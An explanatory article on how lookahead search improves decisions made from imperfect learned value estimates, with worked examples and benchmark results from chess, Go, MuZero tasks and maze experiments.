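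In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand used this threshold to explain why learned policies often become nearly optimal while their value estimates are still far off. He tested it on a chain of 500 states with $\gamma = 0.95$, improving the estimates with repeated rounds of backups. After $k$ rounds, the largest error had shrunk in proportion to $\gamma^k$, and the loss from acting on the estimates had shrunk roughly in proportion to $\gamma^{1.85k}$. Over 50 rounds, that reduces the error about 13-fold and the loss about 115-fold.

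His theorem relates this speed to how common small gaps are. Suppose the probability of encountering a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $c\,t^\zeta$, where a larger $\zeta$ means that close decisions are rarer. For tasks with two actions, Farahmand proved that the loss is at most a constant times $e^{1+\zeta}$, where $e$ is now the largest error in the action values. A mistake can happen only when the gap is at most $2e$, so each mistake loses at most $2e$, and the probability of meeting such a gap is at most $c(2e)^\zeta$. With $c = 1$, $\zeta = 1$ and $e = 0.1$, the average loss per decision is at most $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, compared with 0.2 if every decision were close. Halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter.

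*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that mistakes become less likely but more harmful as the gap grows. Serious losses therefore come from the few states where the gap is large and the network's error is even larger. In the trap above, the true values are −1.0 and about +0.1, so the gap is 1.1 and errors below 0.55 would do no harm, but the network overrates the pawn capture by 1.5.

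The same threshold applies to other sources of error. *A Convergence Framework for Deep $V$-Learning* (2026) applies it to programs that choose actions with a slightly different version of the network from the one analyzed, and adds this difference to the other errors in the scores. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) instead changes the backup so that the learned values of the best and second-best actions are further apart. The change preserves the optimal policy and substantially improved performance in experiments.

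Deeper lookahead limits the program's mistakes to states with smaller gaps in value between the best action and the next best. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and state-value errors of up to 0.1, one step of lookahead can fail only where the gap is at most 0.18, and ten steps only where it is at most 0.07. If the smallest gap in the task is 0.01, 29 steps of exact lookahead always find the best action.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

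Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a different explanation of why a rough estimate can produce good decisions. He writes in terms of costs, so lower numbers are better. The optimal cost $J^*$ satisfies Bellman's equation

$$J^*(x) = \min_u \big\{\, g(x,u) + \alpha J^*(f(x,u)) \,\big\}$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $g$ the immediate cost, $\alpha$ the discount factor and $f(x,u)$ the next state. The equation requires the cost of a state to equal the cost of the best first step plus the discounted cost of what follows. Training produces an approximate solution $\tilde J$.

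Newton's method solves a difficult equation by replacing its curve with the tangent line at the current guess and taking the solution of that linear equation as the next guess. Bertsekas shows that one-step lookahead does the same to Bellman's equation. For a fixed policy there is nothing to minimize, so the equation is linear. The equation for the policy that lookahead picks is the tangent line at the estimate $\tilde J$, and its solution is the true cost of following that policy. The cost the program incurs when it acts on its lookahead is therefore the result of one Newton step from $\tilde J$.

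In a simple control example, a cart is a distance $x$ from its target, and a push $u$ changes the distance to $x + u$. Each step adds a penalty of $x^2 + u^2$, with no discounting. The best control gives a total penalty of $1.618x^2$.

1. Suppose training produced the estimate $\tilde J(x) = 1 \cdot x^2$, which is 38% too low.
2. One-step lookahead minimizes $x^2 + u^2 + (x+u)^2$. The answer is $u = -0.5x$, so the controller always halves the distance.
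3. The true cost of always halving the distance is $1.667x^2$, only 3% above the optimum.
4. Two-step lookahead first improves the estimate with a backup, from $1 \cdot x^2$ to $1.5x^2$. The resulting controller pushes by $-0.6x$ and costs $1.619x^2$, within 0.1% of the optimum.

The improvement is so large because the error after a Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it, as long as the starting estimate is close enough to the solution. A bad estimate can fail completely. If it is zero everywhere, one-step lookahead never pushes the cart, and the cost grows forever. Two-step lookahead turns the zero estimate into $1 \cdot x^2$ and again produces the controller that halves the distance. Bertsekas calls the set of estimates that lead to a finite cost the region of stability, and longer lookahead generally enlarges it. It is also safe to use the true cost of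 a policy that already works as the estimate, because lookahead of any length then yields a policy with finite cost.

Bertsekas concludes from this account that the quality of play depends mainly on the Newton step and that training is secondary. His examples are AlphaZero and TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, both of which played much better with lookahead or simulated continuations than without. The Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues suggest that training matters more than that, because adding a trained network improved the search much more than doubling its simulations did. The cart is also an unusually easy case, because its costs change smoothly and contain no traps. Bertsekas cites extensions of Newton's method to equations with corners, which arise when actions are discrete, but fast improvement still requires an estimate near the solution, and nobody can check that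 for every position in chess.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy values

The bounds describe the worst case, but more search can make the typical case worse even as it improves the worst case. Suppose a program compares 30 lines of play that are all truly worth 0, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The search selects the line with the highest estimate, which is the one the network overrates most. That estimate will average about 0.20, two standard deviations too high. With 1,000 lines, it will average about 0.32.

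This does no harm if all the lines are equally good, but it can if the program also has a safe line worth 0.1, whose value it can calculate exactly. With three noisy alternatives, at least one looks better than the safe line 40% of the time. With 30, this happens more than 99% of the time, so the program nearly always gives up the 0.1. The extra search makes its decisions worse because each added line is another chance for the network to badly overestimate a value.

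Errors in real networks are correlated, which can make the problem smaller. If a network overrates every position with a certain pawn structure by the same amount, comparisons among those positions are unaffected. Monte Carlo tree search also averages many leaf values, which reduces the effect of one overrated leaf, although the search revisits overrated moves most often. In two-player games, the opponent's choices introduce the opposite error, because the lowest of many noisy values tends to be too low.

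Developers can also penalize uncertainty directly. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) describes a robot planner that can score each candidate plan with several learned models. When the robot has to learn from a fixed dataset, the planner averages the scores and subtracts a multiple of their spread. This penalty offsets the advantage a plan gets when one model scores it highly and the others score it poorly.

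### Game-tree pathology

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that deeper search makes decisions less reliable in certain games, even with perfect knowledge of the rules. He called this pathology. The result surprised researchers because chess programs had consistently played better with deeper search.

A simplified game shows how pathology arises. Every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. It is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose 61.8% of positions are won, independently of one another, because this proportion stays the same from one level of the tree to the next. The network misclassifies each position with a probability of 10%, independently of its other errors and at every depth.

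A lost position is one where both moves lead to wins for the opponent. The search classifies it as lost only if the network evaluates both moves correctly, which happens 81% of the time. In a won position, two errors can cancel out, and a single error matters only if it hides the winning move. Over all positions, the error rate is 11.7% after one level of search, 14.1% after two, 16.0% after three and 19.3% after four. The player would judge the position more reliably by using the network's estimate without any search.

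This is consistent with the undiscounted bound, which shows no gain from depth. But ordinary chess positions differ from the toy game in ways that make pathology less likely. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, so a player who is far ahead usually has many winning moves, and one misjudgment rarely makes the search miss them all. Nau found that pathology disappeared in games with this property. Judea Pearl, another early researcher, pointed to games that can end suddenly, where the search finds exact results inside the tree, such as the checkmate in the trap above. Unlike in the toy game, estimates may also become more accurate as the end of the game approaches, which makes deeper leaves more reliable.

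### Using search results to update the values

Search can also spread errors during training. Efroni and colleagues studied a training scheme in which the program chooses actions with $h$-step lookahead, then updates each state's value from the next $m$ rewards and the old estimate of the state it reaches. In the worst case, one update multiplies the largest error by $\gamma^m + \gamma^h$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $m = 1$ and $h = 2$, this factor is 1.71, so the error can grow even though the search is exact. This can happen because the update still relies on values that the search has not improved.

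The remedy uses values that the search has already computed. A search $h$ steps deep produces improved values for the states one step from the root. Without noise, an update based on those values shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma^h$ times its previous size. In the grid world, the ordinary scheme needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls as the improved one. The ordinary scheme eventually converged there, and Efroni and colleagues did not prove that it can fail to converge. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero, which trains its value output on game results, might also benefit from using the search's values.

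Sikchi and colleagues encountered a related problem in robots. Their network learned the values of one policy while a planner chose the actions, so the training data came from behaviour unlike that policy. This can make value learning unstable. They reduced the mismatch by having the planner start from the policy's suggestions and stay close to them.

### Errors in a learned model

The benefits of lookahead described so far depend on an accurate simulation. When the program uses a learned model instead, each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so errors accumulate. If the model assigns up to 2% of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, up to 20% can be on the wrong states after ten steps.

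Sikchi and colleagues derived a bound that includes both kinds of error. For a program that plans $H$ steps, carries out the whole plan and then plans again, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H e + 2\,C(\epsilon_m, H) + \epsilon_p}{1-\gamma^H}$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the model's largest one-step error, $\epsilon_p$ is the loss from failing to find the best plan, and $C$ is the effect of model error over a whole plan. Longer plans reduce the term with the value error $e$ but increase $C$. The denominator is $1-\gamma^H$ rather than $1-\gamma$ because the program uses the value network only once per plan. Most real planners replan after every step, which lets them correct for unexpected outcomes.

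Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, values lie between 0 and 1, rewards are at most 0.1 per step, the model has an error of 2%, and the planner always finds the best plan. If the value estimates are wrong by up to 0.05, greedy choice with an exact first step loses at most 0.90, while planning ten steps with the learned model loses at most 0.41. If the value estimates are wrong by up to 0.01, the greedy bound falls to 0.18, but the ten-step bound falls only to 0.37. By these guarantees, planning with the model is worthwhile when the value estimates are the weaker part of the system. Sikchi and colleagues expect this to be common when data are scarce, and their robots learned from much less experience when they used lookahead.

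Deliberately simplifying a model can also cause trouble. In tasks with random disturbances, a planner can save computation by replacing each disturbance with its typical value. Bertsekas warns that the first step must keep the real randomness, or the lookahead no longer amounts to a Newton step.

Hamrick and colleagues note that published results conflict, since long simulated futures hurt some systems while MuZero keeps improving with depth. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the learned models predicted with those the same actions earned. The predictions were generally too inaccurate to evaluate a policy, and became less accurate as the policy diverged from the one that collected the training data.

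Planning nevertheless outperformed the policy network alone throughout training in these tasks. He et al. attribute this partly to the network's move probabilities, which direct the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The value network at the leaves may also account for some of the gain. The search therefore relies on the policy network to protect it from errors in its own model, and MuZero's performance collapses under a breadth-first search that ignores the policy network's probabilities.

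## How much performance is lost on familiar tasks

Once a network is trained, researchers can measure what search adds by having the network act with and without it. They have done this in Go, chess, video games and simulated robots, on tasks like those in training. In board games the results are Elo ratings. If one player's rating is $d$ points lower than another's, the weaker player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

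$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

A gap of 200 points gives the weaker player 24%, a gap of 400 gives 9%, and a gap of 800 gives 1%.

### Go

In 2017, Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament of Go programs as a player that always chose its most probable move. It was rated 3,055, while the full program, which searched for five seconds per move, was rated 5,185. That gap of 2,130 points implies that the network would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. This estimate comes from linking results against programs of intermediate strength, and nobody can check it by playing.

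AlphaGo Zero's network was still a strong player without search. Evaluating each position once, it would score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,144 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, the network would score about 2%.

### Chess

The most detailed chess measurements come from ChessBench, the dataset and experiments that Ruoss and colleagues published in 2024. In their tournament, each pair of players played 400 games, and each rating has a margin of error of 15 to 25 points.

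| Player without search | Rating | Opponent with search | Rating | Gap | Expected score without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | 1,777 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 693 | 1.8% |
| AlphaZero, value network | 1,992 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 478 | 6.0% |
| Leela, policy network | 2,292 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 566 | 3.7% |
| Leela, value network | 2,418 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 440 | 7.4% |
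| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2,299 | Stockfish, its teacher | 2,711 | 412 | 8.5% |

These gaps are much smaller than the one in Go, partly because a search of 400 simulations is short. AlphaGo Zero could run thousands in five seconds. Draws are also common between strong chess players, which keeps their ratings closer together.

The size of the gap also depends on how the opponent searches. The teacher in the table spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. When Stockfish had the same 1.5 seconds per position but no fixed time for each move, its rating rose to 2,935. The transformer was then 636 points behind, with an expected score of 2.5%.

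The table also shows that each doubling of evaluations gains more points with deeper search than with a single step of lookahead. Switching from AlphaZero's policy network to its value network raised the number of evaluations per move from 1 to about 30, nearly five doublings, and gained 215 points, or 44 per doubling. Going from 30 evaluations to 400 simulations took fewer than four doublings and gained 478 points, or 128 per doubling. For Leela, the gains per doubling were 26 and 118 points. Deeper search gains more partly because it uses the policy and value outputs together.

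Dropping the search did not always save time, either. Leela's policy network chose a move in about 4 milliseconds, but its value network took 117, as long as the search with 400 simulations, because the program evaluated the legal moves one after another. Using the value network alone therefore lost 440 points without making the program faster.

### What makes the gap smaller

Ruoss and colleagues first compared three training targets to find out what the strength of a small transformer with 9 million parameters depends on. With the same million games, the network that learned action values was 492 points stronger than the one that learned only Stockfish's best move, and the one that learned state values was 257 points stronger. But a million games contain about 30 times as many action values as positions. When each network learned from 40 million examples, the advantages over best-move training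 were 252 points for action values and 264 for state values. Action values had done better than state values mainly because there were more of them, while best-move labels remained worse even with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the probabilities of all moves would close most of that gap.

Larger networks were stronger. The main models, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, had ratings of 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299. Each doubling in size added about 60 points between the first two models and 40 between the last two. Even if every further doubling added 40 points, the network would have to be more than 1,000 times larger to match its teacher. The margins of error make this a rough estimate, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether scale alone could close the gap.

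With the number of parameters held fixed, adding layers improved performance on chess puzzles up to about 8 layers. A network with 2 layers solved 55% of the puzzles, one with 8 layers 80%, one with 16 layers 81% and one with 32 layers 80%. A 4-layer network solved only 41%, fewer than the 2-layer network, so single training runs can be misleading. More layers allow more successive steps of computation, which a network would need to look ahead internally.

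Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish up to ten times as long to label each move, but the puzzle accuracy of the model trained on those labels stayed between 83% and 85%. Errors in Stockfish's search apparently did not limit the accuracy of a model this size.

The choice of training positions mattered far more. The standard training set contained each position once. When common positions appeared as often as they do in real games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83% to 50%. With these repeats, much of the training was on the same openings, which fits the earlier argument that an average loss gives rare states little weight.

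The network's design also matters, but ChessBench is misleading on this point. Ruoss and colleagues describe Leela's network, T82, as convolutional, meaning each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. Leela's developers had not fully documented the network at the time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes T82 as a transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads. A transformer can relate any two squares directly. The ChessBench results are therefore not evidence that a convolutional network plays as well as a large transformer.

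*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a convolutional Leela network with 195 million parameters, which was rated 2,096 using its policy output and 2,168 using its value output. The paper's own transformer, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and was rated 2,374 using policy and 2,466 using value. It represents each square separately and adjusts its attention to the way pieces move. An earlier version of the work, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), reported 2,347 and 2,385 for a somewhat larger network.

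These ratings are roughly comparable with those in ChessBench, because Monroe and colleagues fixed the ChessBench transformer's rating at 2,299. Leela-CF's policy output was rated 75 points higher than that transformer and needed about 1/56 of the computation per move. Its value output was about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, but would score only about 9% against the older Leela network with 400 simulations.

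Monroe and colleagues played Leela-CF against the convolutional network with both using search, though they did not rate Leela-CF with search on this scale. Leela-CF was stronger by 105 to 112 points, depending on the time allowed. Without search, its lead was 278 points with the policy outputs and 298 with the value outputs. By these figures, the weaker network loses at least 160 points more than the stronger one when search is removed. The true difference may be smaller, because about half the games with search ended in draws.

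Training a network to play without search has closed little of the gap so far. Miłosz and colleagues continued Leela-CF's training with self-play that used no search. After 2,000 steps, their best version had gained 17 points, give or take 8. That estimate may be too high, because they chose the best of several versions.

They also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. The puzzles did not resemble the positions the network reached in its own games. Puzzle accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of what a network loses without search. In ChessBench, the largest transformer solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, but AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher.

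### Where a network without search goes wrong

Long forced sequences are one weakness. Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela-CF on positions with a forced checkmate and counted a position as solved only if every move the network made kept the mate available. They used 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four moves and 4,465 for mates in five.

| Length of the forced mate | Positions solved | Estimated success on the first move |
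|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The network has more chances to make a mistake in longer mates, so the last column shows an estimate of how often it finds just the first move. This assumes that the position after a correct first move is as hard as an average mate one move shorter. The estimate still falls from nearly 100% to 75%, so even the first move is harder to find in longer mates.

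Such errors cost more against some opponents than others. On the chess site Lichess, the 270-million-parameter transformer earned a rating of 2,895 in 174 fast games against humans, but only 2,299 in 228 games against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape.
- Humans and programs on the site rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.
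- Programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably.

The strong players they recruited to study the games support the last explanation. Most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder.

The transformer earned its Lichess rating of 2,895 against humans, while its teacher, Stockfish, earned 2,713 against programs, so the higher rating does not mean that the transformer overtook Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues call the transformer's play against humans "grandmaster-level". Miłosz and colleagues avoid that label for networks of this kind because online ratings run well above over-the-board tournament ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

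The choice of opponents also affects the measured value of search. In the ChessBench tournament, Leela's rating was 566 points higher with search than with its policy network alone. On Lichess, where it played mostly against other programs, the difference was 396 points, though each Lichess rating comes from only about 40 games.

The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training labels gave all forced mates the same value, so nothing in them favored a quick mate over a slow one. In one game, a 9-million-parameter version chose a mate in five over a mate in three. A network that chooses each move independently may also switch between winning plans without completing any. Each extra move adds another chance of a blunder that could turn a win into a draw or a loss.

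Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by using search in nearly won positions, so their player was not entirely searchless. When the network gave each of its top five moves a win percentage above 99% and Stockfish confirmed that they were winning, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

Its other known weakness was the rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The transformer received only the current board as input, so it could not detect repeated positions. The developers added a check that scored a move as a draw if it would complete the repetition, but this check covered only the next move. The weakness is partly due to the missing game history, which AlphaZero and Leela do receive.

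### MuZero with search removed in stages

Chess ratings show what search adds after training, but not how much of the network's skill came from searching during training. Hamrick and colleagues measured both in MuZero, using eight tasks with ten training runs each. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 is a random network and 100 is full MuZero.

1. The minimal version looked one step ahead to compute training targets and never used search to act. Its median score was 46.7.
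2. A version that used deeper search only for training targets scored 68.5.
3. A version that used deeper search only to choose actions during training, and so to collect better data, scored 66.7.
4. A version that used search for both purposes, but not in the final test, scored 90.3.
5. Full MuZero, which also searched during the test, scored 100 by definition.

Most of the improvement over the minimal version therefore came from search during training. The results varied greatly between tasks.

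| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both, none in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing up a double pendulum | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah: run | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid: stand up | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman, a simpler maze game | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
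| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |

In six of the eight tasks, all but Go and Acrobot, the agent trained with search but tested without it kept at least 87% of full MuZero's score. Training with search that looked only two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search was better in both.

The percentages can make a loss look small. In Sokoban, a score of 88.1 means that the agent solved 85% of puzzles instead of 97%, so it failed about five times as often. In Go, its win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%, a loss of about 235 Elo points.

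Some of the loss may also come from choosing actions at random. Without search, the agents sampled actions from the network's probabilities. Full MuZero sampled from the search's visit counts, giving more weight to the most visited action as training went on. Reducing the randomness can have a large effect. Miłosz and colleagues tested a chess network that also sampled its moves, and concentrating the probabilities on the most likely moves raised its rating by 361 points without any search.

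### More search, and a different search

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents more search than they had used in training, in every task except Go. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual budget, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman scores more than doubled, but the simulator gave the agent information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

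In Sokoban, MuZero did much worse with a five-simulation breadth-first search than when it followed its policy network without search. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper, so five simulations are enough to try all five actions once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest estimated value. Performance also dropped when the search used the real simulator, so errors in the learned model cannot explain the drop. Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to the value network, which seems to be less accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes.

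In chess, choosing the move that leads to the position with the highest estimated value works better than following the policy network. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, may explain part of the difference from Sokoban. Sokoban has a discount factor of 0.99, so a wasted step that the agent can undo lowers the value by only about 2%, and a small error in the estimates can hide it. Losing a queen in chess changes the value far more.

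In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. Even so, scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the kind of maze used in the test.

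### Why board games and control tasks disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the different scales. The same loss in 9×9 Go is 44.5 points on MuZero's scale and about 235 on the Elo scale, which is easier to compare with the chess results. Rewards in a control task also add up over hundreds of steps, so a brief mistake lowers the total only slightly, whereas a chess game has a single result that one blunder can decide.

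Mistakes are also easier to correct in many control tasks. A simulated cheetah that places a foot badly can adjust on the next step, and it has no opponent trying to make it fall. In chess or Go, the opponent looks for the most damaging reply, so the network's rare errors matter more than its average accuracy. Sokoban is in between, because a box pushed into a corner may be impossible to recover, but no opponent steers the agent toward such mistakes.

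Acrobot shows that control tasks can also need search. The agent must swing up a double pendulum that it only partly controls, and it rarely earns rewards. Success may depend on a long series of well-timed actions, which would also make the task sensitive to random choice.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning, even ones that seem to, such as Sokoban. A small loss on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a network can do without search elsewhere.

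### Replacing search with more training

Developers can make up for a smaller search by training the network for longer. Jones measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by training AlphaZero agents on Hex. The agents' Elo ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Neumann and Gros later found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago.

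If the rating also rises with the logarithm of the compute used during play, then

$$\text{rating} = a\log_{10} C_{\text{train}} + b\log_{10} C_{\text{play}} + \text{constant}$$

and the ratio $a/b$ gives the exchange rate. Jones found a ratio of about 1.2, so ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search. At that rate, replacing a search of 400 evaluations with a single evaluation by a network of the same size would take roughly 160 times as much training.

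The effect of search on a fixed network is also predictable. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of Jones's results for agents that had trained with 64 search nodes per move and then played with other numbers of nodes. The curve accurately predicted the agents' strength at search sizes left out of the fit.

Jones had expected play to require much less compute than training, and was surprised that compute in one could so easily replace compute in the other. He attributes this to a search having to solve only one position, while training has to cover them all.

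If the Hex trade-off between training and search applied to chess, replacing search with extra training would reduce total computation only after roughly 1.4 trillion moves. AlphaZero's 44 million training games took about 3.5 trillion network evaluations, assuming 100 positions per game and 800 simulations per position. Replacing 400 evaluations per move with one would require 160 times as much training, or about 560 trillion evaluations, and would save 399 evaluations per move. An operator who needs an answer within a few milliseconds might still choose the extra training for far fewer moves.

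## What is lost when the world or the goal changes

Most of the measurements so far come from systems whose rules and goal stayed the same after training. A stored value depends on both. If a network rates a state at 0.81 because a reward lies three steps away, it will still do so after someone moves the reward or blocks the path. A search recomputes the value from its model, so its choices can change as soon as the model is updated.

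### The devaluation test

Psychologists use this difference to tell planning from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Experimenters then let it eat its fill of that food, which makes the reward less attractive, and give it access to the lever again. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adapt with little or no difficulty, while overtrained rats keep pressing the lever as before.

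The lever delivers no food during the test. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that extensively trained actions look insensitive to devaluation only when food is withheld in this way. If the lever did deliver food, the rat could learn from eating the devalued food that pressing is no longer worthwhile, and the test would measure how fast the rat learns instead of whether it plans.

A companion test changes the world instead of the goal, so the rat still wants the food but pressing the lever no longer produces it. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe how the two tests distinguish Edward Tolman's theory from Edward Thorndike's. Tolman held that animals learn which outcome an action leads to, so either change should affect their behaviour. In Thorndike's theory, the situation triggers the response directly, so neither change should affect behaviour until the animal has new experience.

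Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, connected these findings to reinforcement learning. They proposed that the brain has one system that plans with a model and another that looks up stored action values. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes the two as a "tree" and a "cache". The cache stores the value of each action but not the state it leads to, so new information about a state cannot change the stored value. In this literature a cache need not be an exact table, and Kool (2018) includes function approximators, such as neural networks.

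Daw and colleagues also proposed that control goes to whichever system's predictions are less uncertain. Stored values become more reliable with practice, which would explain why long training turns planned actions into habits. An operator who removes the search leaves the stored values in control permanently, even if they become unreliable.

Failing the test does not prove that an action is a habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that an animal may know the consequences of its action but fail to retrieve or use that knowledge. A network that looked ahead internally, but toward the old reward, would also fail.

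### The same test for a network

The test also works for a searchless policy, a trained network that picks actions without search. In the grid below, a robot starts at S and earns 1 point for entering G, which ends the run. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall.

```
+---+---+---+---+
| S   a   b   G |
+   +---+---+   +
| c   d   e   f |
+---+---+---+---+
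```

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three-move route along the top is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the five-move route along the bottom is worth $0.9^4 = 0.656$. After perfect training, the stored values are 0.81 for S, 0.9 for a and 1 for b, and the robot takes the top route.

Suppose a door closes between b and G, or the point moves from G to d. The table shows what the robot earns if nobody retrains the network. Both searches use a correct model of the changed grid, but their leaf values come from the old network.

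| Change | Network alone | One-step search | Five-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Door closes between b and G | 0 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Point moves from G to d | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

When the door closes, the network sends the robot to b and then into the closed door forever. Because its weights are fixed, the network does not learn from these failures, as a rat eventually would. The amortization gap at S, the difference in outcome between the search's choice and the network's, was zero before the change. Compared with the five-step search, it is now 0.656, all the reward available. When the point moves, the robot walks competently to the old goal. This differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the intended goal stays the same and the system pursues another.

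The one-step search fails even though its model is correct. The model predicts that moving right from b will leave the robot at b, but the old network still gives b a value of 1. Bumping into the door therefore scores $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, while going back to a scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

Deeper search helps, but from b the robot reliably turns back only if it searches seven moves deep. A plan to bump into the door $h$ times scores $0.9^h$, because only discounting lowers the stale value. The way round takes seven moves and is worth $0.9^6 = 0.53$. Six bumps score the same, and seven score 0.48. With four possible moves at each step, a search that deep covers 16,384 sequences. From S, five moves are enough, or 1,024 sequences.

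### Mazes with moved openings

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) studied this failure in larger mazes. Their agent starts in the upper-left corner of an 8×8 grid and has to reach the lower-right. Two horizontal walls cross the grid, each with one opening on the left or the right. They trained AlphaZero agents on mazes with the two openings on opposite sides, then moved one or both openings.

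The network's only input was the agent's coordinates, which did not show that an opening had moved. Without search, an agent that always took the network's preferred move would follow its old route to the closed opening and stay there. The experiments therefore test whether a search with an accurate model of the new maze can overcome a network trained only on the old one.

Standard AlphaZero search struggles with this because the old network's move probabilities direct it toward the old route, and the network's values are too high for positions near the closed opening. Tamassia and Böhmer also tested a version that ignored the move probabilities and explored all moves evenly. It did better in some mazes, but it still used the old values, and it spread its simulations over so many branches that it could not look far ahead.

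As in the small grid, bumping into a wall carries no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95, a stale value takes 14 bumps to fall by half. The estimate falls even more slowly because the search averages over all its visits, including the early ones with high values. Standard AlphaZero discards the tree after each real move and starts again with the old values.

Tamassia and Böhmer's method, Extra-Deep Planning, keeps the old network and makes three changes to the search.

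1. It sets the exploration constant $c$ in the selection formula to zero. The search always follows the move with the highest average value, which produces a narrow, deep tree.
2. It keeps the relevant part of the tree after each real move. If several branches lead to the agent's current state, it keeps the deepest one.
3. It blocks loops. If a move leads to a state that already occurs on the same path, the search removes that move from the tree.

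Exploring less can help after the world has changed, because a greedy search follows a wrong estimate far enough to reveal the error, while a search that spreads its effort evenly checks many wrong estimates too briefly to correct any. Blocking loops then forces the greedy search to move on. In the small grid, a search at b could no longer stay at the door, and the only path that doesn't repeat a state leads back through S and round to G. The standard versions also did best with low exploration constants, 0 or 0.1.

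The researchers measured discounted return instead of success rate. An agent that reaches the goal after $t$ moves scores $0.95^t$, and one that has not reached it after 100 moves scores zero. The shortest possible route on this grid takes 14 moves, so the best possible score is 0.49. A route of 28 moves scores 0.24.

On average, over ten trained networks with ten test runs each, Extra-Deep Planning beat both standard versions in every changed maze. The difference was largest when both openings had moved. In those mazes, standard AlphaZero barely improved even with a fairly large search budget, while Extra-Deep Planning solved them with a small one.

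Removing one change at a time showed how much each contributed:

| Version | Small search budget | Larger search budget |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | Solves the maze | Solves the maze |
| Exploration constant of 1 instead of 0 | Clearly worse | Slightly worse |
| New tree after every move | Worse still | Smaller loss |
| Loops allowed | Close to zero | Close to zero |

A search that allowed loops never reached states beyond the obstacle, even with a tree of 512 nodes. With loops blocked, the search reached the goal many times.

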